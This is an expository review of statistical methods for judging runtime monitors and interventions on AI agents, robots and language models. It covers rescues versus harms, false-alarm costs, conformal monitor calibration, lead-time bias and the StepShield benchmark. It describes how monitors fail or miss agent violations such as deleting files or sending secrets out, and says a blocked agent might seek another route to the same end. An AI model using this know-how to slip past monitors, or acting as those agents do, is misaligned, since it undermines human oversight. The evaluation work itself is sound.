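
A randomised experiment gives a success rate without the intervention, s₀, and a success rate with it, s₁. The difference is the net effect, which many combinations of rescues and harms could produce. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, worked out the limits. The share of runs rescued, R, must satisfy

max(0, s₁ − s₀) ≤ R ≤ min(s₁, 1 − s₀).

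The share of runs rescued, R, must be at least the net gain, s₁ − s₀, where s₁ and s₀ are the success rates with and without the intervention. R can't exceed the share of runs that fail without the intervention or the share that succeed with it. The share of runs harmed is R − (s₁ − s₀).

These limits can be wide. Xiao and colleagues tested a recovery program on 300 episodes of household tasks, of which 211 succeeded without the program and 220 with it. Those totals alone are consistent with anything from 9 rescues and no harms to 89 rescues and 80 harms, or from one rescue per 33 episodes to one per 3.4. Because the researchers had paired runs, they could count 11 rescues and 2 harms.

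If an intervention can never harm a run, the rescue rate equals the difference in success rates with and without it. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is a poor assumption for runtime interventions, which often spoil runs that would have succeeded.

More data of the same kind doesn't narrow the limits. Kallus (2022) proved in *What's the Harm?* that even unlimited experimental data leave the number harmed unknown except in special cases, such as when one of the two outcomes is certain. His example is a treatment that helps a quarter of people and harms another quarter. Its average effect is zero, and its success rates would match those of the useless intervention in the coin-flip example.

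Information about the tasks can narrow the range of possible harm. Suppose the success rate is 50% both with and without the intervention, so the share of runs harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 50%. If half the tasks are easy ones with a 90% success rate and half are hard ones with a 10% success rate, and the intervention changes neither rate, then at most 10% of runs were harmed. Partial knowledge of how causes and effects are connected can also narrow the range, and *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) develops this approach.

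### McNemar's test

Evaluators with paired runs usually check the balance of rescues and harms with McNemar's test, which dates from 1947. It ignores pairs with the same ending, since they contribute nothing to the net effect. If the intervention made no difference to the chance of success, each remaining pair would be equally likely to be a rescue or a harm, like a coin toss. For b rescues and c harms, *EvoUndo* (2026) gives the exact formula as

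p = 2 × Pr[X ≤ min(b, c)],

where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses and p cannot exceed 1. The 17 rescues and 10 harms that Xiao and colleagues counted when an agent's information was out of date give p = 0.25. A split at least that uneven would occur a quarter of the time by chance. The 15 and 11 changed results in the coding study give p = 0.56.

An intervention can cause harm even when the p-value is high. Twenty-five rescues and 25 harms give p = 1 whether the intervention caused all of them or they all happened by chance. *Instability Floors* (2026), on fairness tests of medical agents, notes that the test can miss opposite effects that cancel out. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) used three pairs of robot runs for each scene. Treating these repeats as independent could have made the p-values too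 small, so the paper's main results rely on a method that resamples whole scenes.

### Paired runs on household tasks

Xiao and colleagues combined several of these methods in their household experiment. To limit chance differences between the paired runs, they set the model to always choose its most likely next word. They also varied how many actions the agent took between receiving faulty information and observing its surroundings again.

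The timing results come from 93 tasks that the agent completed when left undisturbed. An immediate look raised success by 7.5 points when the agent's information was outdated and lowered it by 6.5 points when the information was correct, a gap of 14 points. When the look came after one action, the gap was 18 points, with 15 rescues and 4 harms among the runs with outdated information. The gap was 15 points after two actions and 14 after four. These estimates are too uncertain to identify the best time to look. The choice of tasks also matters, because all these runs would have succeeded with correct information if left alone, so a fresh look in that condition could cause harm but not a rescue. In a separate set of 100 tasks that included some failures, the gap for an immediate look was only 4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −5 to 14.

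The researchers also tested something close to a sham, in which the agent spent a step looking around but the software hid what it saw. Across 65 tasks with outdated information, the real look rescued 10 runs and harmed 1, while the look with hidden results rescued 9 and harmed 2. Both rescued eight of the same tasks. Most of the benefit therefore didn't depend on the new information that the intervention was meant to supply. Interrupting the agent by asking it to replan worked less well. It raised success by only 1.5 points with outdated information and lowered it by 15 points with correct information.

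Their router, the program that decides when to look, estimates three probabilities from signs such as repeated actions and lack of progress. These are the chance that the agent has faulty information, the chance that it will succeed if left alone (p₀), and the chance that it will succeed after a fresh look (p₁). The router then calculates a rescue score, (1 − p₀)p₁, and a harm score, p₀(1 − p₁), and counts the harm score double. If both chances of success are 50%, as in the coin-flip example, both scores are 0.25 and the router leaves the run alone. Xiao and colleagues stress that these scores are not the true probabilities of rescue and harm, which can't be determined from the two success rates alone.

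The researchers tested the router on 75 new tasks, each with correct information and with three kinds of faulty information. It intervened in 16.3% of the 300 episodes. Its gain was three points, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.67 to 5.67 points. It produced 11 rescues and 2 harms, or one rescue per 27 episodes and one harm per 150. McNemar's test would give p = 0.02, but it doesn't account for each task appearing four times. The researchers' own test does, and gives p = 0.034. Nine of the 11 rescues and both harms occurred when the information was two steps out of date.

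The router did not intervene in any of the 75 episodes with correct information, which is encouraging, although its true rate of intervening in such episodes could still be as high as about 4%. It is less clear that predicting the effect of a fresh look is better than detecting that something is wrong. An ordinary anomaly detector that intervened about as often produced 6 rescues and no harms. The router's lead of one percentage point is within the margin of error, and it would disappear if a harm counted 2.5 times as much as a rescue.

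### Steering a medical model

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, show how much a sham intervention can change the interpretation of a result. They gave two language models 400 short patient cases, of which 144 needed urgent action and 256 were benign, and altered the models' internal activity to try to correct missed hazards. Steerling-8B processes text through 33,732 named medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. The researchers changed concepts linked to hazards, and for the sham they changed randomly chosen concepts instead. In Qwen 2.5 7B, they added a pattern to the internal activity, based on the difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed. For the sham, they added a random pattern.

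| Model | Change | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken | Net |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Steerling-8B** | Hazard concepts off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| **Steerling-8B** | Random concepts off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | Targeted pattern, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | Random pattern, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | Random pattern, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |
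| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | Targeted pattern, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |

Random concepts corrected more missed hazards than the 17 that the hazard concepts corrected in the first row, and McNemar's test found no significant difference between the two interventions (p = 0.84). Without this sham comparison, the 17 corrections might have suggested that the hazard concepts had some influence on the missed cases. The random changes may also have done little more than produce a new set of answers. Steerling-8B initially caught 47 of the 132 hazards in this part of the test, or 36%. If every hazard had a 36% chance of detection each time, a rerun with no intervention would fix about 30 of the missed hazards and break about 30 of the correct detections, close to the 26 and 29 that random concepts produced.

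The targeted pattern at strength 10 looks much better, with 19 corrections and 4 broken detections (McNemar's test, p = 0.003). The researchers ran out of computing time before testing a random pattern at that strength, but at strength 5 the targeted pattern had a net gain of 10 while the random one had a net loss of 6. This makes a real effect plausible, but its size is uncertain because they calculated the pattern from the same 144 hazards they tested it on.

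Some of the corrections may also be changes in wording only. The scoring program looked for phrases such as "call your doctor" and did not count answers that told a care coordinator to contact the patient's doctor. With a refined version, the number of hazards that Qwen had originally missed fell from 79 to 39. Basu and colleagues argue that this problem affects steered and unsteered answers equally, so it does not bias their estimates. But if steering only made the model switch to a phrase the original program looked for, the program would still have counted a correction.

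The biggest gap is that the paper doesn't report how often either model wrongly flagged the 256 benign cases after steering. Before steering, Steerling-8B flagged 78 of them and Qwen flagged 40. A pattern that made Qwen more likely to flag every case would also fix many missed hazards and lose few correct detections. If it added more than 15 false alarms among the 216 benign cases that Qwen had correctly cleared, total errors would rise. The balance would be worse in ordinary use, where hazards are rarer. In the 200 real patient messages in the test, Qwen missed 9 hazards and correctly cleared 170 benign cases. Fixing a quarter of those misses would catch about two more hazards, and new false alarms on 2% of the cleared cases would outnumber them, though a missed emergency is usually far worse than an unnecessary call to a doctor.

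## When an alarm is worth acting on

Counts of rescues and harms show how an intervention has performed, but a developer also needs a rule for deciding which alarms to act on. Doctors face the same choice when a test suggests a disease without proving it. Their standard method weighs the gain from treating sick patients against the loss from treating healthy ones. This method assumes that treating a real case helps, so it needs some changes before it suits AI monitors.

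### The threshold probability

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p. Treatment brings a gain B if the disease is present and a loss H if it is absent. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, give the rule in its simplest form, which is to treat when the expected gain, p·B, exceeds the expected loss, (1 − p)·H. Rearranging gives

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, pt. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) credits the idea to Pauker and Kassirer, who defined B as the difference treatment makes to a patient with the disease and H as the difference it makes to a patient without it.

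*A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy.

The threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. In another of their examples, a drug cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of patients. If the two events are equally bad, only patients whose heart attack risk is above 10% should take it. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%.

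### Net benefit

The formula for net benefit scores a monitor or test on all n cases it assessed, including those in which it raised no alarm:

Net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × pt/(1 − pt).

TP is the number of correct alarms, and FP is the number of false ones. The factor pt/(1 − pt) equals H/B and converts false alarms into the same unit as correct ones. At a threshold of 10%, the factor is 1/9, so nine false alarms cancel out one correct alarm. A net benefit of 0.07 is equivalent to seven correct alarms per 100 cases with no false ones. A decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds, since people disagree about how bad a false alarm is.

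The formula also covers the two strategies that need no monitor. Never intervening has a net benefit of zero. Always intervening catches every real case and treats every other case needlessly.

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) compares two tests for a condition that affects 20% of patients. If the tests were monitors and the patients were 1,000 runs, 200 of which would fail, the sensitive monitor would flag 190 failing runs and 400 good ones. The specific monitor would flag 100 failing runs and 40 good ones. The table gives the net benefit of each strategy. The 50% column extends the paper's calculation.

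| Strategy | pt = 5% | pt = 10% | pt = 20% | pt = 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Never intervene** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always intervene** | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0 | −0.600 |
| **Sensitive monitor** | 0.169 | 0.146 | 0.090 | −0.210 |
| **Specific monitor** | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.090 | 0.060 |

The sensitive monitor is the better choice at any threshold between about 2% and 20%, even though it classifies only 59% of runs correctly and the specific monitor classifies 86%. Below that range, false alarms matter so little that intervening in every run is better than using either monitor. Above 20%, the specific monitor is better, and above about 32%, the sensitive one is worse than having no monitor. Both have an AUROC of 0.725, so a developer can't use that measure to choose between them.

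Vickers and colleagues warn against using the curve to pick the threshold. The developer should first set the threshold by deciding how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed failure, then check which monitor does best at that threshold. A cut-off chosen for accuracy can lead to poor decisions. In data on deaths from heart disease, Rousson and Zumbrunn found that the most accurate cut-off for their model was about 31%. For a doctor whose own threshold was some way from 31%, using that cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one.

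### When a correct alarm does not help

The net benefit formula assumes that every true positive has the same expected benefit and every false positive the same expected harm, whatever the predicted risk. Quintana, Schmid and colleagues (2025) state this assumption in *Evaluating clinical utility of multi-category outcome risk prediction models*. It fits AI interventions poorly, because a correct alarm may not prevent the failure. When Vasudev and colleagues calculated the effect of undoing steps only in runs that were going to fail, most of those runs still failed.

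Medicine has a version of net benefit that counts outcomes instead of correct diagnoses. *Method for evaluating prediction models that apply the results of randomized trials* (Vickers, Kattan and Sargent, 2007) defines it as the fall in the rate of bad events, minus the share of patients treated multiplied by the smallest reduction in risk that would make treatment worthwhile. In the paper's example, giving chemotherapy to all 1,000 patients cuts deaths from 400 to 350, while treating only the 650 selected by a prediction model results in 355 deaths. For patients who would want at least a 5-percentage-point reduction in risk, the net benefit is zero for treating everyone and 0.0125 for using the model.

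For a runtime monitor, the formula can be adapted as follows:

Net benefit = (TP/n)·g − (FP/n)·h·w.

Here g is the share of correctly flagged runs that the response rescues, h is the share of wrongly flagged runs that it spoils, and w is how bad a harm is relative to the good of a rescue. This adaptation doesn't come from the medical papers. If each response also costs money or staff time, that cost has to come off for every alarm, correct or false. Acting on an alarm is then worthwhile, apart from such costs, when the probability of failure exceeds

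h·w / (g + h·w).

If a harm is as bad as a rescue is good, w is 1 and the threshold has the same form as the break-even failure rate, d/(r + d). If the response rescues one in six correctly flagged runs and spoils one in five wrongly flagged ones, the threshold is 55%. These are roughly the rates Vasudev and colleagues measured across all runs for Qwen-3-8B on questions. At these rates, 1,000 runs with the two monitors from the table would turn out like this.

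| Strategy | Share of interventions in failing runs | Rescues | Harms | Net |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Never intervene** | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always intervene** | 20% | 33 | 160 | −127 |
| **Sensitive monitor** | 32% | 32 | 80 | −48 |
| **Specific monitor** | 71% | 17 | 8 | +9 |

Only the specific monitor helps, because only its alarms are correct more than 55% of the time. The original formula would rank the strategies in the same order if the developer had set the threshold at 55%. A more serious problem is that g and h can differ between runs, and then no single threshold is right for every run.

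Jain and Vedam (2026) derive the closest published formula in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*. It covers a response that abandons the run and starts again with the remaining budget. If the fresh attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the first, then g equals s and h equals 1 − s. Suppose half of all runs fail and the monitor correctly classifies 90% of failing runs and 90% of successful ones. With the same monitor, restarting at every alarm lowers the success rate by 5 percentage points if fresh attempts never succeed, makes no difference if they succeed 10% of the time, and raises it by 35 points if they succeed 80% of the time.

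Restarting flagged runs raises the success rate only if the fresh attempts succeed more often than those runs would have if left alone. In the example, 10% of flagged runs would have succeeded if left alone, so fresh attempts must succeed more than 10% of the time.

The same paper has data on real coding agents, but it replaces the monitor with a fixed rule that restarts the agent after 16 of its 30 allowed calls to the model. Jain and Vedam estimated the rule's effect by replaying recorded attempts at seven bug fixes. For an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna, the rule raised success by 2.3 points, and the whole gain came from one failed attempt at one task. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which often finished its work after the 16th call, it lowered success by 42 points.

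The researchers also devised a statistical check that recommends restarting or continuing only when the evidence for one task is strong enough. None of 103 comparisons passed, but we can learn little about restarts from this because none could have passed. The researchers had five attempts per task, and even five successes against five failures would have left the confidence intervals overlapping. A comparison would have needed at least 14 attempts on each side to pass.

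### Better calibration and better decisions

A monitor's score is calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the runs it gives a 30% risk of failure do fail. Calibration matters when a developer sets a threshold by weighing the harms of false alarms and missed failures, because the score must then be an accurate probability. Vickers and colleagues point out that dividing every predicted risk by ten leaves the AUROC unchanged but gives a patient with a 40% risk a prediction of 4%. At a threshold of 10%, Assel and colleagues calculate a net benefit of 0.124 for a well-calibrated model and 0.037 for one that ranks patients equally well but severely underestimates their risk.

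Calibration still can't show which failing runs the response would rescue. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this with agents on household tasks in ALFWorld. They replayed each run to a chosen point and tried each of three actions from there: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, and quitting. They measured each decision rule by its regret, the difference in value between the best available action and the one the rule selected.

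Recalibrating the agent's confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318, even after the researchers chose new thresholds. The method changed the scores but kept their order, so thresholds could pick out the same groups of runs as before. If a run that the expert could save and a run that was already lost had the same score before recalibration, they still had the same score afterwards.

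Training the monitor to predict the value of handing over to the expert, instead of whether the agent would fail, reduced regret from 0.513 to 0.094. The inputs, learning method and type of decision rule stayed the same. The expert in these tests was close to ideal, which makes handing over unusually valuable.

In a test on 300 new tasks with GPT-5.4 as the expert, a controller trained on the outcomes of the different actions handed 35% of tasks to the expert, and 45% of all tasks succeeded. The controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48%, and 37% of all tasks succeeded. Handing over every task gave a 40% success rate. The better controller's advantage over predicted failure is convincing, but its advantage over quitting every task at the outset is less so. The scoring subtracted a point for a failed task and nothing for quitting, and on that scale the controller beat quitting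 by only 0.03 points per task, with no confidence interval.

The benefit also depends on the response to the alarm. On HotPotQA, where the only available response was to have the same model check its answer, the better-trained controller reduced regret by 0.019 (95% confidence interval −0.020 to 0.061). Training on outcomes roughly doubles the work of collecting data because it requires running the alternatives, but in a separate ALFWorld test, a well-chosen quarter of the extra runs gave 92% of the improvement.

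### Two robot policies and the price of a reset

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues apply this reasoning to robots in *RESCUE*. They tested two policies, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, which are programs that control a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction. They recorded 1,562 simulated runs, 262 of which failed, and saved the full state every eight or ten steps. To measure whether a run could still succeed from a given point, they ran 128,340 counterfactual branches from these saved states. In each branch, the robot either carried on or first made a fixed recovery movement.

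They evaluated a third response, stopping and starting again, with a cost model based on ordinary logs. One reset counts as 1 unit, and the time for a typical successful run counts as 0.1 units. The robot keeps trying until it completes a task, so a failed run leads to a reset whether or not a monitor stops it early. A correct alarm therefore saves only the time left before the run would have reached its limit of 220 steps, while a false alarm causes an extra reset.

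The model gives a break-even false-alarm rate, the highest rate at which the monitor is no worse than never intervening. In simplified notation it is

f* = p/(1 − p) × s·V/K,

where p is the failure rate, s is the share of failing runs that the monitor catches, V is the time saved by a correct alarm and K is the full cost of a false one. For OpenVLA-OFT and the monitor that looks for lack of movement, p is 13.7% and s is 87.9%. The average correct alarm comes at step 133 and saves 87 steps, so V is 0.09. A false alarm costs a reset (1) and a fresh attempt (0.30), less the time that the interrupted run would still have taken (0.06), so K is 1.24. About 14 correct alarms are needed to pay for one false alarm, and the monitor raises only two.

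With OpenVLA-OFT, the monitor would break even at a false-alarm rate of 1.01%, but its actual rate was 7.25%. With π0.5, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even a detector that recognised every failing run at its first step would break even at a false-alarm rate of only 2.8% to 3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0% to 2.4% with π0.5.

The usual measures did not reveal this. The researchers assessed five monitors on up to four sets of runs each, making 15 combinations, and judged each combination by five common criteria: three forms of AUROC, one score that combines accuracy with speed, and one test of whether alarms came in time. The monitors met the criterion in 61 of these 75 verdicts. They met it in none of the 15 verdicts on whether using a monitor had a lower cost than never intervening. To pass, a monitor had to show an advantage beyond the margin of error, so the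 15 failures do not prove that every monitor made things worse. The verdicts also overlap because they reuse the same runs and related measures.

Comparing the monitors only with random alarms raised at the same rate would have been a weaker and misleading test. Five of the 15 combinations beat the random alarms, but so did a monitor that the researchers had deliberately inverted, on all four sets of runs. A rule that stopped every run at step 168 added 0.004 units to the cost of a completed task with OpenVLA-OFT, compared with 0.084 for the lack-of-movement monitor.

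When the researchers chose the monitors' alarm thresholds to minimise cost, five of the eight combinations of monitor and response raised no alarms on new runs. Replacing the reset with the recovery movement cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but with either policy, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening.

These results depend on the weight given to a reset, though less than one might expect. If a typical successful run is worth half a reset instead of a tenth, the lack-of-movement monitor still causes a net loss of 0.055 units per completed task. If the formula is extended beyond the values in the paper, the monitor would break even once a reset counted for less than about four fifths of a typical successful run. If resets counted for nothing, it could have a false-alarm rate of about 15% and still break even. Many software agents are closer to having a reset weight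 of zero than a robot is, because restarting a program loses little beyond the work already done.

The harm caused by a failure matters at least as much. Every failed run in the study ran out of time, and the model includes no penalty for broken objects or injured people. Adding a penalty for damage to the same formula, which the paper does not do, shows that the lack-of-movement monitor would be worth using if each failure it stopped would otherwise have caused damage equivalent to about 0.6 resets, provided the alarm came before the damage. The finding that monitors lose more than they save therefore applies to failures that only waste time, and a monitor for dangerous acts needs a separate calculation.

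The monitors are also at a disadvantage because the two policies usually succeed, which leaves few failures to catch and many good runs to interrupt. Adding noise to OpenVLA-OFT's movements made it fail more often. In the noisier version, 87 of 150 runs failed, and an ideal detector could have a false-alarm rate of up to about 10% and still be worth using. This limit rises slowly as the policy gets weaker, because the new attempt after a false alarm is also more likely to fail. With the weakened policies, a monitor that reads the policy's internal activity did better than never intervening in three of six tests. Its largest advantage was 0.043 units per completed task, in a test where 34% of runs failed.

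### What a guaranteed false-alarm rate leaves out

A developer who knows how many false alarms are acceptable still has to keep the monitor within that limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to do this, called CRC Monitor after the statistical method it uses, conformal risk control. A second model scores the output for safety at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold.

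The developer sets the threshold on past outputs that people or another model have labelled safe or unsafe. A higher threshold catches more unsafe outputs and interrupts more safe ones. The method picks the highest threshold at which

(false alarms + 1) / (safe outputs + 1) ≤ ε,

where ε is the chosen limit. With 99 safe outputs and a limit of 5%, the threshold may allow at most four false alarms. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the past outputs were unusually easy.

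The method performed about as well as a more complex one on mathematics problems. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* reports that, with a limit of 20%, the method caught about 80% of the wrong solutions by Mistral-7B and 75% of those by Claude Haiku 4.5. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, it caught 32%, against 54% for the complex method. The guarantee held in these tests, but it does not cover how many unsafe outputs the monitor will catch. Schirmer and colleagues can instead guarantee a limit on missed detections, but with more false alarms.

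The guarantee also holds only on average. If many developers each calibrated a monitor this way, their average false-alarm rate would be within the limit, but some would exceed it. A stricter version keeps the rate within the limit with a chosen probability, such as 90%, but catches fewer unsafe outputs. Both versions assume that future outputs resemble past ones, and the rate can drift far when they don't. In the robot study, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues tuned one monitor to a 5% false-alarm rate by ordinary means, and the rate averaged 26.5% on new tasks.

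Even if a guarantee on the false-alarm rate holds perfectly, it doesn't show whether acting on an alarm is worthwhile. Claude Haiku solved 90% of the mathematics problems and Mistral 26%. If both monitors had false-alarm rates of exactly 20%, about 71% of the alarms for Haiku would interrupt a correct solution, compared with 8% for Mistral. By the test for restarts, starting again would help only if Haiku then solved more than 71% of its flagged problems, or Mistral just over 8%. Restarting could therefore lower Haiku's accuracy and raise Mistral's under the same guarantee.

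*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites PrefixGuard, a monitor tested on four agent benchmarks, as evidence that a monitor can rank runs well and still give few useful first alarms when false alarms have to be rare.

A developer could combine the two approaches by first working out the break-even rate and then using it as the limit ε. For the lack-of-movement monitor and OpenVLA-OFT, the limit would be about 1% instead of the usual 5%. The method would need at least 99 successful past runs to set a threshold for a limit that low. The developer would also have to recalculate the break-even rate at each candidate threshold, because a stricter monitor catches fewer failures and catches them later.

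## Early alarms and the time they appear to gain

An early alarm leaves more time to act than a late one, but it may still come too late for any response to work. Evaluators can therefore badly overrate a monitor if they measure only lead time, the interval between an alarm and the moment the failure would have become apparent anyway. Cancer researchers have long known of this problem, and a large trial of lung cancer screening shows how misleading lead time can be.

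### Longer survival without fewer deaths

Suppose a man has a lung cancer that will kill him at 70. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 68, he survives two years after diagnosis. If an X-ray finds the tumour at 64 but treatment can't cure it, he survives six years and counts as a five-year survivor, although he still dies at 70. Mistaking the four extra years after diagnosis for longer life is called lead-time bias. *Considering lead-time bias in evaluating the effectiveness of lung cancer screening* (Yang, Wang and Wang, 2021) points out that it affects any study that follows patients only from diagnosis.

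The Mayo Lung Project, which ran from 1971 to 1983, randomly assigned 9,211 male smokers to two groups. Doctors offered one group a chest X-ray and a sputum test every four months for six years, and advised the other to have the same tests once a year. Marcus, Bergstralh and colleagues (2000), in *Lung Cancer Mortality in the Mayo Lung Project*, followed the men until the end of 1996.

| | Frequent screening | Usual care |
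|---|---:|---:|
| **Lung cancers diagnosed by July 1983** | 206 | 160 |
| **Five-year survival after diagnosis, counting only lung cancer deaths** | 35% | 19% |
| **Lung cancer deaths by the end of 1996** | 337 | 303 |
| **Lung cancer deaths per 1,000 person-years** | 4.4 | 3.9 |

Five-year survival was almost twice as high in the screened group, yet slightly more of its men died of lung cancer. The difference in death rates could be due to chance (p = 0.09). The confidence interval runs from a 5% reduction in deaths to a 30% increase, so screening may have prevented a few deaths, but far fewer than the survival figures suggest.

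Marcus and colleagues think overdiagnosis is a more likely main reason for the gap in survival than lead time. The gap remained when they measured survival from the date each man entered the trial, which removes the effect of earlier diagnosis. Overdiagnosis, the detection of harmless tumours, adds survivors to the statistics without preventing any deaths. Of the men diagnosed by July 1983, 65% of the screened group (133 men) and 74% of the other group (119 men) had died of lung cancer by the end of 1996.

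Shi, Tian and colleagues (2011), in *Exploring the uncertainties of early detection results*, dispute this explanation. In their computer simulation of the trial, adding harmless tumours barely improved the match with the real data, while assuming that the screened men had a higher risk of cancer from the start improved it significantly. If the men did have a higher risk, screening may have had a real benefit that the trial didn't show. But the only difference in smoking they found was about half a cigarette a day, and they doubt that it mattered. The question can't be settled from the survival figures, since a real benefit, earlier diagnosis and harmless tumours would all raise them.

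### The same error in an AI run

Suppose that at step 10 an agent deletes the only copy of a file it needs, and the task visibly fails at step 50. One monitor raises an alarm at step 20 and another at step 45. Neither alarm can save the run, because the file is already gone. Yet the first has a lead time of 30 steps and the second only 5, so the first appears to have gained 25 steps.

Evaluators can correct for this by counting outcomes from the start of the run and including all runs, flagged or not. The run fails at step 50 with either monitor when steps are counted from the start, so the apparent gain disappears. Unflagged runs need to be included because a monitor can raise the success rate of its flagged runs simply by flagging more good ones. Suppose 20 of every 100 runs fail whatever the monitor does. If it flags exactly those 20, none of the flagged runs succeed. If it also flags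 20 good runs, half of the flagged runs succeed, but the overall success rate is still 80%.

### Why monitors catch the slow faults

A monitor is more likely to catch a fault that is visible for longer before it does damage. If the monitor checks a run every 10 steps, its chance of catching a fault is the number of steps for which the fault is visible divided by 10, up to a maximum of 1. It has a 20% chance of catching a fault that is visible for 2 steps, and it always catches one that is visible for 10 steps or more. This assumes that the fault is equally likely to start at any point between checks and that the monitor recognises every fault it sees.

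Suppose 100 fast faults are each visible for 2 steps and 100 slow ones for at least 10. If the monitor catches 20 of the fast faults and all 100 slow ones, slow faults make up half of all faults but 83% of those caught. This overrepresentation of slow faults is length bias, and Marcus and colleagues call overdiagnosis its most extreme form.

Length bias can make a useless response look effective. Suppose agents recover from 40% of slow faults and 10% of fast ones without help, and the response to an alarm does nothing. Agents recover from 42 of the 120 faults the monitor catches, or 35%, and from 8 of the 80 it misses, or 10%. An evaluator who compared the two groups would credit the monitor with a gain of 25 percentage points. Comparing all 200 runs with and without the monitor would correctly show no gain, since agents recover in 25% of runs either way.

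Checking every step removes this gap, but a monitor that needs several steps of evidence has the same problem. For example, the lack-of-movement monitor in the robot study can't raise an alarm until the arm has been nearly still for some time.

### StepShield and the timing of alarms

*StepShield* (Felicia, Eniolade and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for measuring when monitors raise their alarms. The first version, from January 2026, contains 9,213 coding-agent runs, written by language models and based on real incidents. Some include a violation, such as deleting files without permission or copying secrets to an outside address, and labels mark the step where it begins.

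The main measure is the early intervention rate, which originally counted any alarm raised at or before the first violation. Under that definition, a language model acting as a judge scored 59% and a set of fixed pattern-matching rules scored 26%. The definition was seriously flawed because it rewarded alarms about harmless steps, so a monitor that flagged the first step of every run would have scored 100%.

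The revised metric is the share of detected violations for which the monitor raised its alarm at the violation or within the next three steps. The rules scored 23%, about the same as the 24% expected from flagging a random step. On average, their alarms came five steps before the violation.

The table gives results for 216 new runs, half of which contain a violation. The third column is the product of the first two and gives the share of all violations that the monitor flagged in time. The last three rows show results with the judge on different models, all from 2025.

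| Monitor | Violations detected | In time, of those detected | In time, of all violations | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Pattern rules** | 86% | 23% | 20% | 77.8% |
| **Rules first, then judge** | 76% | 40% | 30% | 44.4% |
| **GPT-4.1-mini** | 95% | 89% | 85% | 5.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4** | 93% | 93% | 86% | 5.6% |
| **o4-mini** | 88% | 97% | 85% | 0.9% |

The early intervention rate makes o4-mini look clearly better than GPT-4.1-mini, but it leaves out the violations each model missed. The two models flagged the same share of all violations in time. The advantage of o4-mini is that it raised far fewer false alarms.

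The false-alarm rates may not carry over to other runs. On an older and larger set, the rules flagged 18.6% of clean runs and the GPT-4.1-mini judge flagged 36.4%, the reverse of their ranking in the table. Felicia and colleagues attribute the reversal to having developed the rules on the same templates that produced the older set's clean runs.

StepShield assumes that an early flag changes the outcome, but does not show it. The monitors read runs that were already written, and nobody blocked an action or let an agent continue after a warning. The benchmark also reports "tokens saved", the share of the text from the violation onwards that would not have run if the alarm had stopped the agent. The GPT-4.1-mini judge scored 91%, but this figure covers only violating runs in which the alarm came at or after the violation, so it leaves out the work lost by stopping clean runs. Felicia and colleagues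 calculate that if 8.1% of runs contained a violation, about 40% of this judge's alarms and 91% of the rules' alarms would be false.

Three steps can also be too long a delay, since an alarm three steps after an agent deletes a database still counts as early. This matters less for the GPT-4.1-mini judge, whose typical alarm came at the violating step. In StepShield's design, the monitor sees each action before it runs, so a system that blocked flagged actions could have prevented many of these violations. Researchers would still need an experiment to find out what agents do after being blocked, because an agent might try another way to reach the same end or fail a task it could have finished safely.

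### The last point at which a response can work

To judge whether an alarm comes in time, evaluators need to know how long the run remained recoverable. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured this in their robot study using a recoverability horizon, the last saved point in a run from which at least one available response has an estimated 50% or greater chance of succeeding in the time left.

They first tested the simplest option, letting the robot carry on. They added small random disturbances to its movements, so a run that had originally failed could sometimes succeed when replayed from a saved point. Of 66 failed runs by OpenVLA-OFT on the main set of tasks, only 14 had a recoverable point. The median horizon in those runs was step 44 of 220. Where the robot later dropped an object, the horizon came a median of 34 steps before the drop, so someone waiting for a visible mistake would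 usually have acted too late.

The researchers then added their fixed recovery script, in which the robot stops, releases any object it is gripping and pulls back before trying again. With both options available, 34 of the 66 runs had a recoverable point, and the median horizon moved to step 64. The failures were the same, so the added response accounts for the entire difference. In the other 32 runs, neither option reached a 50% chance of success at any point, so even a perfect monitor could have done little except stop the run.

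The script did not help everywhere. When the researchers weakened the same robot policy by adding more noise, 50 of 51 failed runs had a recoverable point if the robot carried on, but only 43 did if it used the script. With still more noise, 51 of 87 failed runs had a recoverable point if the robot carried on, compared with 41 if it used the script. The script takes 20 to 30 steps and can make the robot drop an object it was holding properly, which may explain the lower counts.

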